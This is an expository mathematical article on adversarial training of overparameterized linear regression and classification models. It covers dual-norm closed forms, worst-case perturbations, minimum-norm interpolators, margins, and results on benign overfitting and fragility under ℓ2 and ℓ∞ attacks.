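# Adversarial training of overparameterized linear models

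## The adversarial training objective for linear models

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do limited damage. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error on the training data, whereas adversarial training minimizes its average error after each training input has been moved, within a fixed distance, to the position where the error is largest. Interest in the method grew out of work on neural networks, where changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network fail.

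A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of its input features. It is about the simplest model that shows the same fragility. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) recount in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that linear models served in the early debate as a counterexample to the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear. The linear models here are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training points. Such models are common in genetics. For instance, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, predict wheat traits from whole-genome data on only 504 wheat lines.

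Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that some very large neural networks behave roughly like linear models on a fixed set of derived features, because training barely moves their weights from the random starting values. The connection to linear models is looser for adversarial training than for ordinary training, since an attacker changes a network's raw input, while the linear analysis lets the attacker change the features directly.

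### The min-max problem

The training set has n points, each with an input xᵢ of p features and a response yᵢ. The attacker may add a perturbation Δxᵢ to each input, subject to ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the budget and ‖·‖ is the attack norm. The two attack norms that matter most are ℓ∞, the largest absolute change to any feature, and ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the change.

In regression the responses are real numbers, the model predicts x·β with weights β, and adversarial training with squared loss solves

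minimize over β: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δxᵢ)·β)².

In classification each yᵢ is a label, +1 or −1, and the model with weights w predicts the sign of x·w. Call y x·w the score of a point: it is positive when the classifier is right. A decreasing function h turns the score into a loss, usually the exponential loss h(z) = exp(−z) or the logistic loss h(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). Adversarial training then solves

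minimize over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ of h(yᵢ (xᵢ + Δxᵢ)·w).

In both problems, the attacker knows the weights and picks a separate perturbation for every point. For a linear model, the inner maximization can be solved exactly in a few lines of algebra, whereas for a deep network an exact solution takes too much computation, so practitioners approximate it.

### Closed forms through the dual norm

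A perturbation Δx changes the prediction of a linear model by Δx·β and has no other effect. All that matters about the attacker, then, is the set of values that Δx·β can take. The dual norm measures it:

‖β‖∗ = the maximum of Δx·β over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1.

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, ‖β‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ℓ2 norm, ‖β‖₂, is its own dual.

An attacker with budget δ can raise the prediction by up to δ‖β‖∗ and, by symmetry, lower it by as much. Smaller perturbations produce smaller shifts, so the possible shifts fill the interval from −δ‖β‖∗ to δ‖β‖∗. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to reduce the ℓ2 problem to a maximization over one number, and the same reduction works for any norm.

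For regression, write e = y − x·β for the error before the attack and r for the shift. The squared error after the attack is

(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r².

The term r² is largest at either end of the interval. The term −2er is largest at the end where r has the opposite sign to e. Both terms therefore peak together at that end, and the maximum is

**(|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖∗)².**

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the formula this way, with Hölder's inequality supplying the limit on r.

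Classification is easier still. The loss falls as the score rises, so the attacker lowers the score as far as the budget permits, which is by δ‖w‖∗. The worst-case loss is

**h(y x·w − δ‖w‖∗).**

This argument requires only that h is decreasing. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles et al., 2019) proves the result for ℓ2 attacks under that assumption. If the loss is also convex, one theorem covers both regression and classification, because a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint.

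When h is convex, both training problems are convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The two formulas use the dual norm differently, though. Expanding the regression formula gives

e² + 2δ|e|‖β‖∗ + δ²‖β‖∗².

Without the middle term, the objective would be squared error plus a penalty on the squared norm, much like ridge regression, which penalizes ‖β‖₂². The middle term contains |e|, which has a kink at e = 0. Near an exact fit, this term grows in proportion to |e|, while squared error grows only as e². The kink is why adversarial training in regression can return an exact fit for a range of budgets up to a threshold δ̄, rather than only in the limit as the budget goes to zero. In classification, the norm appears inside the loss, where it is subtracted from the score.

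### The worst perturbations

The maximization also tells the attacker what to do. Under an ℓ∞ attack every feature moves by the full δ, in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

- in regression, Δx = −δ sign(e) sign(β);
- in classification, Δx = −δ y sign(w).

Under an ℓ2 attack the perturbation points along the weight vector, so features with large weights move most:

- in regression, Δx = −δ sign(e) β/‖β‖₂;
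- in classification, Δx = −δ y w/‖w‖₂.

The ℓ∞ formula for classification corresponds to the fast gradient sign method, which attacks a neural network by moving each input feature by δ according to the sign of the loss gradient. The method relies on a linear approximation of the network, but Ribeiro and colleagues verify that one step gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier, where no approximation is needed.

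In classification, the perturbation depends on the label and the weights but not on the input. For given weights, the attack therefore shifts all positive examples by one vector and all negative examples by its opposite. In regression, the direction of the attack depends on the sign of the error. The attacker raises the prediction if it is already too high and lowers it if it is too low. If the model fits a point exactly, both directions increase the loss equally.

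For example, when x = (1, 1), y = 1, β = (3, −1) and δ = 0.1, the prediction is 3 − 1 = 2, so the error is −1 and the clean squared error is 1. The prediction is already too high, so the attacker increases it further. The dual norms are ‖β‖₁ = 4 for the ℓ∞ attack and ‖β‖₂ = √10 ≈ 3.16 for the ℓ2 attack.

| Attack | Perturbed input | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
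| ℓ∞, δ = 0.1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 2.4 | 1.96 |
| ℓ2, δ = 0.1 | about (1.095, 0.968) | about 2.316 | about 1.73 |

The closed form gives the same values, (1 + 0.1 × 4)² = 1.96 and (1 + 0.1 × 3.16)² ≈ 1.73. A change of 0.1 in each feature nearly doubles the squared error, from 1 to 1.96.

An attacker's strength depends on the norm as well as the budget δ. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all p features by δ at once, so the perturbation can have Euclidean length up to δ√p, compared with δ for an ℓ2 attacker. The ratio is about 1.4 with two features and 100 with ten thousand.

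### Interpolators and minimum norms

Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let y be the vector of responses. A linear model with coefficients β is an interpolator if it fits every response exactly, so that Xβ = y. If p > n and the rows of X are linearly independent, this system has infinitely many solutions for any y, even pure noise. If β is one solution and v is a nonzero vector with Xv = 0, then β + v is another. All solutions of Xv = 0 form a space of dimension p − n, so a larger surplus of features leaves more freedom in choosing β.

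Every interpolator has zero clean squared error, so this error cannot be used to choose among them. The usual choice is an interpolator of smallest norm, which depends on the norm used. The minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator is unique, and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives its formula, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, for inputs of full row rank. The minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator has no such formula and may not be unique. In signal processing, finding it is called basis pursuit, a method for recovering signals with few nonzero entries.

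With a single training point x = (2, 1) and y = 1, the interpolators are all the pairs (β₁, β₂) with 2β₁ + β₂ = 1. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.2), which spreads the weight over both features. The one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature, where each unit of weight adds more to the prediction.

The adversarial objective does differ between these two models. At an interpolator every error e is zero, so the closed form reduces to δ²‖β‖∗². The worst-case training loss therefore ranks interpolators by dual norm alone. With δ = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ attack, (0.5, 0) has a worst-case loss of 0.0025 and (0.4, 0.2) has 0.0036. Under an ℓ2 attack the order reverses, with losses of 0.0025 and 0.0020 respectively.

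Ordinary training also leads to a particular interpolator, even though every interpolator has zero training loss. Gradient descent on the clean squared loss, started from zero weights with a step size small enough to converge, reaches the interpolator with the minimum ℓ2 norm.

1. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs xᵢ, so the weights never leave the span of those inputs.
2. Any two interpolators differ by a vector v orthogonal to every xᵢ, so the span contains exactly one interpolator β₀, and any other has the larger squared norm ‖β₀‖₂² + ‖v‖₂².

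Only the first line is about gradient descent, since the second is a property of the equations and holds for every algorithm. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) makes this distinction explicitly. In the example above, each gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights move in that direction until they reach (0.4, 0.2).

This preference for one solution among many that fit equally well is the optimization method's implicit bias. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent starting from nonzero weights finds the interpolator nearest to its starting point in ℓ2 distance. It also shows that, when gradient descent starts from zero, adding momentum or computing the gradient on random subsets of the data does not change the solution, provided that the method converges to an exact fit.

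For the squared loss, the result for gradient descent and the ℓ2 norm does not fully carry over to other norms. Steepest descent generalizes gradient descent by measuring the size of each step in another norm, but it does not always find the interpolator that is smallest in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with the ℓ4/3 norm that holds even as the step size goes to zero.

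### Separable data and margins

In classification, the counterpart of an exact fit is linear separability. The training data are linearly separable if some weight vector w classifies every point correctly, that is, if yᵢ xᵢ·w > 0 for all i. The classifiers here have no intercept, so the decision boundary, where x·w = 0, passes through the origin.

When p is greater than n and the inputs are linearly independent, an overparameterized linear model can separate the data under any assignment of labels, even a random one. This is because Xw = y has a solution when the labels are treated as regression responses. Since each label is +1 or −1, every score yᵢ xᵢ·w then equals 1.

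The raw score is a poor measure of safety, because doubling w doubles every score without changing a single prediction. Distance to the boundary does not have this defect. To put an input on the boundary, an attacker must shift x·w by its full value, and a perturbation of size s shifts it by at most s‖w‖∗. The distance from x to the boundary, measured in the attack norm, is therefore |x·w|/‖w‖∗. The attack-norm margin of a classifier that separates the data is the smallest such distance over the training points:

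γ(w) = minimum over i of yᵢ xᵢ·w / ‖w‖∗.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. The quantity is also commonly called the dual-norm margin, after the norm in the denominator. With an ℓ2 attack, it is the margin that a support vector machine maximizes, which is the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point.

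For the point x = (1, 1) with label +1 and the weights w = (3, −1), the score is 2. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the point by (−0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 1.5), where the score is zero. The ℓ2 distance is 2/√10, or about 0.63.

The largest attack-norm margin that any w achieves on the data is γ. If δ < γ, some classifier gives every training point a positive score under every perturbation within the budget, so the data are robustly separable. If δ > γ, then for every classifier the attacker can push at least one training point to the wrong side. For overparameterized data, the minimum-dual-norm solution of Xw = y provides a quick lower bound on γ. It gives every point a score of 1, so its margin is 1/‖w‖∗, and the data are robustly separable for every budget below that number.

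### Why regression has a finite solution and separable classification does not

For any positive budget δ, the regression objective has a finite minimizer. The worst-case loss at each data point is at least δ²‖β‖∗². At β = 0, the objective equals the average of the yᵢ², so no minimizer can have a dual norm larger than the root mean square of the responses divided by δ. Since the objective is continuous, it attains its minimum within that bound.

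By contrast, if the data are robustly separable, some w has a margin greater than δ, so every worst-case score yᵢ xᵢ·w − δ‖w‖∗ is positive. Multiplying w by a positive number a multiplies both terms, and so each worst-case score, by a. As a grows, the loss falls toward zero but never reaches it, because the exponential and logistic losses are positive at every finite score. In the one-point example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the weights (3, −1) have a worst-case score of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and an exponential loss of about 0.20. Scaling them to (30, −10) raises the worst-case score to 16 and lowers the loss to about 0.0000001, without changing the margin or any prediction.

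This difference arises because a regression response fixes the scale of the prediction, whereas a label fixes only its sign. In regression, large weights therefore give the attacker more power without any gain to offset it. A classifier can keep scaling up its weights, and as long as its margin exceeds the attack budget, its scores grow faster than the attack's effect on them.

Li and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the exponential loss. For δ < γ, the objective has infimum zero and no finite minimizer. For δ > γ, a finite minimizer exists, and the problem is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights. A large enough budget thus makes classification behave like regression in this respect, but no linear classifier can be robust to such a budget on the whole training set.

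In regression, the objective largely determines where the minimizer is, whichever algorithm is used. In classification on robustly separable data, the loss has no minimizer. The weights diverge, and their limiting direction, the limit of w/‖w‖₂, determines the predictions. The loss approaches zero along every direction whose margin exceeds δ, so the direction reached depends on the optimizer.

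## Why minimum-norm interpolators can be fragile

On the training set, an interpolator's worst-case loss depends only on the dual norm of its weights. On new data, a model also makes errors without any attack. Its clean risk R(β) is the expected squared error on a new, unperturbed point, and its adversarial risk R_adv(β) is the expected squared error after the attacker moves that point within the budget. An interpolator can have a very small clean risk and a very large adversarial risk. This matters for adversarial training too, because it also returns an interpolator when the budget is small.

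### Adversarial risk and the size of the weights

For a new point with error e, the worst-case squared error is (|e| + δ‖β‖∗)². Averaging over new points gives

R_adv(β) = R(β) + 2δ‖β‖∗ E|e| + δ²‖β‖∗².

The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. For an upper bound, E|e| is at most √R(β) by Jensen's inequality, and with that substitution the right-hand side becomes a perfect square, (√R(β) + δ‖β‖∗)². Since (a + b)² never exceeds 2(a² + b²), Ribeiro and Schön arrive at

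**R(β) + δ²‖β‖∗² ≤ R_adv(β) ≤ 2 (R(β) + δ²‖β‖∗²).**

The adversarial risk is within a factor of two of the clean risk plus δ²‖β‖∗². If a sequence of models has bounded clean risk, its adversarial risk goes to infinity exactly when δ‖β‖∗ does. Studies of ordinary regression often derive formulas for both the clean risk and the norm of the weights, and these can be reused to analyze adversarial risk.

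The size of the weights indicates how fragile a model is only relative to the scale of the inputs. Dividing every input by 10 and multiplying every weight by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but an attacker with the same δ can now change them ten times as much. Any claim that a model becomes more fragile as it gains features therefore depends on how δ compares with the size of the inputs as p grows.

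### Mismatched norms

The minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator keeps the ℓ2 norm small, but the damage from an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the ℓ1 norm. With p features, the ℓ1 norm of a weight vector can be as much as √p times its ℓ2 norm.

Ribeiro and Schön show how bad this can get with an example adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The response y is a standard normal variable. Given y, each of the p features is an independent normal variable with mean y/√p and variance 1/p, so each one is a faint and noisy copy of the response. The model gives every feature the weight 1/√p. Its prediction, for a given y, has mean

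p × (1/√p) × (y/√p) = y

and variance p × (1/p) × (1/p) = 1/p. The clean risk is therefore 1/p, which vanishes as features accumulate. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 1 for every p, but their ℓ1 norm is p × 1/√p = √p.

Because the error is normal with variance 1/p, its mean absolute value is √(2/(πp)), and the adversarial risk under an ℓ∞ attack has an exact formula:

R_adv = 1/p + 2δ√(2/π) + δ²p.

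For a fixed budget, this grows linearly with the number of features. If the budget shrinks as δ = c/√p, the last term equals c² for every p, so the error still does not vanish. With 10,000 features and c = 0.5, the attacker moves each feature by 0.005, about a third of its standard deviation. The clean risk is 0.0001 and the adversarial risk is about 0.26. An ℓ2 attacker with the same δ of 0.005 raises the risk only to about 0.0002.

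It would be wrong to blame the estimator for this. When the response rises by c, the mean of every feature rises by c/√p, so an attacker who shifts every feature by c/√p imitates the input that a different response would have produced. No accurate linear model can avoid the problem. A weight vector β predicts, on average, y times Σβⱼ/√p, so accuracy requires Σβⱼ to be close to √p, and the ℓ1 norm can't be smaller than that sum. Here the fragility comes from the data and the attack norm. (Ribeiro and Schön find similar behavior when they fit the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator to samples from this distribution.)

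In other data the estimator is at fault. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and the response is x·θ plus noise of variance τ², where θ holds the true weights. If p and n grow together with p/n fixed above 1, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator satisfies, in formulas that Ribeiro and Schön take from Hastie and colleagues,

‖β‖₂² ≈ ‖θ‖₂² n/p + τ² n/(p − n),

R(β) ≈ ‖θ‖₂² (1 − n/p) + τ² n/(p − n) + τ².

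The first term of the norm comes from the signal. Without noise, the interpolator is the projection of θ onto the span of the n training inputs. Projecting a vector onto a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space preserves, on average, a fraction n/p of its squared length. The ℓ2 norm therefore falls like √(n/p) as the number of features p grows.

The ℓ1 norm doesn't fall along with the ℓ2 norm. A vector that points in a random direction has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√p times its ℓ2 norm, and the factor of √p cancels the ℓ2 norm's decline. The ℓ1 norm therefore stays at about 0.8√n ‖θ‖₂, however many features there are. Ribeiro and Schön prove the decline of the ℓ2 norm when the inputs and noise are sub-Gaussian (with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's) and the distribution of the inputs looks the same in every direction. They state the behavior of the ℓ1 norm as a conjecture,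 supported by simulations.

Suppose only the first feature matters, so that θ = (1, 0, …, 0), and there is no noise. The true weights have ℓ1 norm 1. With 100 training points and many more features, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator has an ℓ1 norm of about 8, because it spreads small weights over all the irrelevant features. An ℓ∞ attacker can perturb all of those features at once.

The following values come from the formulas above, for ‖θ‖₂ = 1, τ² = 1 and n = 100, with the ℓ1 norm estimated as 0.8√p times the ℓ2 norm.

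| p/n | Clean risk | ‖β‖₂ | ‖β‖₁ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.1 | 3.30 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 11 |

The table assumes that each feature keeps variance one as p grows, so the input's Euclidean length grows too. Dividing the inputs by √p keeps their typical length constant but multiplies every weight by √p. The ℓ2 norm of the weights then levels off at about 14 for large p, while the ℓ1 norm climbs from about 195 at p/n = 2 to about 1,130 at p/n = 100. The level at which the ℓ2 norm settles is proportional to √n, so under this scaling more training data makes the interpolator more fragile. Dividing by √(log p) instead keeps the largest feature at a roughly constant size, and the ℓ1 norm then grows only as √(log p).

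A model that always predicted zero would match the clean risk of 2.0 in the table's last two rows, so nobody would want those interpolators. Ribeiro and Schön therefore also simulate a case in which extra features help. The response depends on 20 hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy linear combination of them. They divide the inputs by √p, fit the interpolator to 200 points, and attack it with δ = 0.1. As they add features beyond p = n, the clean risk and the adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks both keep falling, but the adversarial risk under ℓ∞ attacks rises linearly with p. When they divide the inputs by √(log p) instead, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk stays roughly flat.

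So the effect of overparameterization on a linear model's robustness depends on the attack norm, and the two norms give opposite curves for the same weights. The most dramatic results come from combining an ℓ∞ attack with a budget proportional to the Euclidean length of the input. Ribeiro and Schön point out that some influential early examples of adversarial fragility in high dimensions use this combination, often implicitly.

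### Close to p = n

The first row of the table has by far the largest norm because the term τ² n/(p − n) grows without bound as p approaches n from above. When p < n, the norm of the least-squares solution has a similar term, τ² p/(n − p).

The peak comes from the singular values of X, which measure how strongly the training inputs vary along different directions. Fitting a noise component of size a along a direction with singular value s takes weights of size a/s. When X is square and random, its smallest singular value is usually close to zero, so modest noise in that direction requires very large weights. Adding features raises the smallest singular value to roughly √p − √n for normally distributed inputs. There are then many more ways to fit the same noise, some of which need only small weights.

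Clean risk has the same peak, followed by a second decline as p grows past n. The name for this pattern is double descent. By the risk bounds, adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks must inherit it, since both of its ingredients have it. With ‖θ‖₂ = 1 and τ² = 1 as before, and a budget of 2, the sum R(β) + δ²‖β‖₂² takes these values:

| p/n | R(β) + 4‖β‖₂² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 55 |
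| 2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 2.9 |

The adversarial risk lies between one and two times each sum. It is below 5.8 at p/n = 10 and at least 10 at p/n = 0.5. The overparameterized model is thus more robust than the smaller one, although both have a clean risk of about 2. Simulations by Ribeiro and Schön closely follow the bounds.

On this kind of data, this apparent benefit of larger models is partly an artifact. As p/n grows, the interpolator becomes robust to ℓ2 attacks because its weights shrink toward zero, so its predictions depend less and less on the input. A model that always predicts zero is unaffected by changes to its input, so its adversarial risk equals its clean risk of 2. The simulation with 20 hidden variables is better evidence that extra features can improve clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness together.

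The peak near p = n is easy to avoid in practice by adding or removing features. In these formulas, it disappears when there is no noise (τ² = 0).

### The cost of fitting noise

Noise can inflate the weights far from p = n as well. For any interpolator, Xβ = y. Multiplying a vector by X stretches its length by at most σ₁(X), the largest singular value of X, so ‖y‖₂ = ‖Xβ‖₂ ≤ σ₁(X)‖β‖₂, and

**‖β‖₂ ≥ ‖y‖₂ / σ₁(X).**

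The bound holds for every interpolator and every vector of responses. If the responses are pure noise, ‖y‖₂ is about τ√n, so the weights must have a norm of at least about τ√n/σ₁(X) even though there is nothing to learn.

The bound can be loose on realistic data, because one strong feature is enough to make σ₁(X) large. Suppose there are 1,000 training points with noise variance 0.1, one feature with variance 1 and true weight 1, and a million irrelevant features with variance one-millionth each. Then σ₁(X) is about √1000 ≈ 32 and ‖y‖₂ is about 33, so the bound guarantees only that the norm is at least about 1.

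We can remove the component along the strong feature's column from y and from each column of X, and Xβ = y still holds. The remaining responses are almost pure noise, with length about √(1000 × 0.1) = 10. Only the weak features remain in X, and its largest singular value is now about 1. By the same inequality, every interpolator has an ℓ2 norm of about 10 or more, compared with 1 for the true weights.

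Despite this, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator predicts well. To memorize the noise in one training response, it adds to its weights a small multiple of that training point's weak features. A new point's weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of every training point, because a million dimensions leave plenty of room, so the memorized noise barely affects the new prediction. Beyond the unavoidable noise in the response, the clean risk is about

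0.1 × (1/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.0002.

Orthogonality no longer protects the model when an attacker chooses the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.1 is about 7 percent of the typical input length, but if it points along the weight vector, which has norm 10, it shifts the prediction by 0.1 × 10 = 1. This alone adds a squared error of about 1, some 5,000 times the excess clean risk. The same attack on the true weights would add a squared error of 0.01.

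### Benign overfitting under attack

The good predictions on clean data in this example are a case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the pattern in the example is general under ℓ2 attacks. They compare predictions with x·θ instead of the noisy response, so a perfect model has a clean risk of zero.

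They assume that each input is a linear combination of independent sub-Gaussian components with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, along orthogonal directions. The response has mean x·θ and noise variance τ², and the analysis averages over random signs of the true weights. Let T_k be the total variance of all directions after the first k. Two effective ranks then describe how evenly the directions share this tail variance:

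r_k = T_k / λ_{k+1} and R_k = T_k² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If m directions have equal variance and make up the whole tail, both ranks equal m. The critical index k* is the first k at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n. Up to k*, the directions are strong enough for the training data to reveal the signal in them. After k*, the tail is spread so thinly that it serves mainly to absorb noise. With T short for T_{k*} and θᵢ for the true weight along direction i, the condition for benign overfitting is that these four quantities go to zero as n grows:

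- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions compared with data points;
- n/R_{k*}, so that the tail has far more than n effective directions;
- Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ², the signal that lies in the tail;
- (T/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ, the error from shrinking the strong directions, because the tail acts on them like a ridge penalty.

Earlier work by Tsigler and Bartlett had established that the clean risk of the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator then goes to zero. Hao and Zhang add one requirement: τ² must be large compared with T/n, in the sense that their ratio goes to infinity. Their first theorem is that, for any fixed budget δ > 0,

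R(β) → 0 while R_adv(β)/δ² → ∞,

both in probability. The proof runs through the risk bounds and a lower bound on the weights. With high probability over the training inputs, the expected squared norm of the interpolator is at least a constant times

nτ²/T.

In the example with a million weak features, T = 1 and this expression equals 100, which matches the norm of about 10.

How fast the adversarial risk grows depends on the variances. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, λᵢ = i^−(1+1/√n) and τ² = n^−1/4. Then T is about √n, and the lower bound, which scales as nτ²/T, grows like n^1/4. Raising it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. If the noise variance stays constant, the bound grows like √n.

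### Whether ridge regression helps

A natural remedy is ridge regression, which accepts some training error to get smaller weights. It works well in the example above. Minimizing ‖y − Xβ‖₂² + 10‖β‖₂² divides the squared norm of the noise-fitting weights by about (1 + 10)² = 121, from 100 to 0.8, but shrinks the weight on the strong feature by only about 1 percent. Clean risk stays near 0.0002 because shrinkage raises it about as much as fitting less noise lowers it.

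The second theorem of Hao and Zhang identifies data for which no ridge penalty does this. Write β_λ for the ridge solution with penalty λ and β₀ for the interpolator. Under further conditions, for every λ > 0,

R(β_λ) / (‖θ‖₂² R(β₀)) + R_adv(β_λ)/δ² → ∞.

With a small ridge penalty, the weights still explode. With a penalty as large as λ₁, the solution loses a constant fraction of the signal. For penalties in between, either the adversarial risk diverges or the clean risk becomes many times that of the interpolator.

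The further conditions exclude data like the example, where all the signal sits in one strong direction. They require the signal to be spread over many directions whose variances decline slowly. The exact requirement uses a "cross effective rank",

s_k = T_k Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ² / (‖θ‖₂² λ_{k+1}²),

which must reach n√(max{k*/n, n/R_{k*}}) at some index w* smaller than k*. In addition, shrinking any much stronger direction has to cost far more clean accuracy than the interpolator loses, and the noise must be small relative to the signal in the first w* directions. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, one can keep just the leading directions and get accuracy and robustness together. Their reservation is that in practice one rarely knows where to cut.

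The theorem also doesn't show that accuracy and robustness can't coexist. It compares the ridge solution's clean risk with the interpolator's clean risk, which goes to zero. A ridge solution whose clean risk goes to zero more slowly may keep its adversarial risk bounded without contradicting the theorem.

### What carries the result, and what later work changes

The norm explodes mainly because of the noise condition, which requires τ² to be large compared with T/n. This is equivalent to requiring that nτ²/T, the lower bound on the squared norm, go to infinity. The condition is often mild. If some strong direction keeps a fixed variance and a fixed true weight as n grows, the fourth benign-overfitting requirement forces T/n to zero, so any constant amount of noise is enough.

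The result fails without noise, because the interpolator is then a projection of the true weights θ and its ℓ2 norm can't exceed theirs. Hao and Zhang conclude that overfitted noise causes the fragility. That conclusion holds for ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks a noiseless interpolator can still have a far larger ℓ1 norm than θ, as the single-relevant-feature case showed. Exact fitting without noise can also do harm that the size of the weights doesn't capture.

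Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that the theorem depends heavily on the linear model and the data distribution, and that it covers only one interpolator when others might do better. Within linear regression, the others do not avoid the problem. They all have a larger ℓ2 norm than the interpolator in the theorem, and the ℓ1 norm of any vector is at least its ℓ2 norm. So under the same conditions, the adversarial risk of every linear interpolator, including the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, explodes for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

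Peng and Yang bound the adversarial risk of every method that fits the data exactly, without assuming a linear model. They assume only that the true function is smooth, that the inputs are spread over a cube of fixed dimension p, and, for their lower bounds, that the noise is normal. The mechanism is simpler than in the linear model. An interpolator predicts the noisy response at each training point, so an attacker who can move an input onto a training point can make the model repeat that point's noise. About nδᵖ training points lie within reach of a new input. Once this number exceeds a multiple of log n, the worst-case adversarial risk of even the best interpolator grows like log(nδᵖ). Allowing training errors of order √(log n) is enough to restore the best achievable rate.

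In a simulation with 80 training points on an interval of length 4, an ordinary local polynomial fit had a median error of 0.072 without an attack, and a variant that interpolates had a median error of 0.093. Under an attack with δ = 0.05, these errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

This result is far more general than Hao and Zhang's, but it has little bearing on overparameterized linear models because it holds p fixed while n grows. Interpolators stop converging at a budget of order n^(−1/p). For 10,000 points, this budget is 0.01 in two dimensions and about 0.9 in a hundred, which is nearly the full width of the cube.

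A similar gap affects neural networks. Hao and Zhang extend their theorem to wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is nearly linear in its derived features. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) argue that the assumptions of that extension effectively reduce the network to a linear model of its inputs. They prove divergence without those assumptions, again at a rate of at least log(nδᵖ), and their proof also covers a kernel built to make overfitting benign on clean data. Stopping training early avoids the divergence and achieves the best possible rate. However, they too hold the input dimension fixed, and they leave open the case where it grows with n.

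For linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the result on clean accuracy to interpolators that minimize other ℓp norms, from any fixed p above 1 up to ℓ∞, without requiring normally distributed inputs. This range excludes the ℓ1 norm, which matters most for ℓ∞ attacks. Hao and Zhang study the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so these other interpolators have ℓ2 norms at least as large. They would therefore be both accurate and fragile on any data that satisfied both sets of conditions.

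## Small budgets in regression return the minimum-norm interpolator

For every positive budget up to a threshold δ̄, adversarial training returns the same solution, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm. Budgets this small therefore do not cure the fragility of interpolators, even though the training objective directly penalizes the dual norm that an attacker exploits.

Within this range of budgets, ℓ2 adversarial training gives the same model as ordinary training, because gradient descent on the clean loss already reaches the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator from zero weights. Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training instead returns a minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, regardless of the budget's size within the range.

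*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) argued that such a threshold exists. *Regularization properties* (Ribeiro et al., 2023) gave its exact value.

### One training point

With a single training point (x, y), the training loss is the square of

|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖∗,

so it is enough to minimize this expression. Suppose the weights have dual norm b. The best choice of direction moves the prediction toward y by b‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the size of the input in the attack norm. Until the prediction reaches y, the expression equals

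|y| − b‖x‖ + δb,

which is a straight line in b with slope δ − ‖x‖. Past the exact fit, the slope is δ + ‖x‖, which is always positive. If δ < ‖x‖, the line falls all the way to the exact fit and the minimum is there. If δ > ‖x‖, the line rises from the start and the best weights are zero. At δ = ‖x‖ the line is flat, and every partial fit ties with both extremes.

The threshold is therefore δ̄ = ‖x‖. An attacker with that budget can move the input to the origin, where every linear model predicts zero, so fitting the response no longer reduces the worst-case error.

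In the talk *Overparametrized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro (2023) plots the expression for |y| = ‖x‖₂ = 1 and several budgets δ. Between zero weights and the exact fit, its value falls from 1 to 0.5 when δ = 0.5 and rises from 1 to 2 when δ = 2.

A small budget still allows an exact fit because absolute error has a kink at zero. Each extra unit of weight removes a fixed amount of error until the fit is exact, so a penalty with a smaller slope can't prevent an exact fit. Squared error flattens as it approaches zero, so even a tiny penalty would leave some error.

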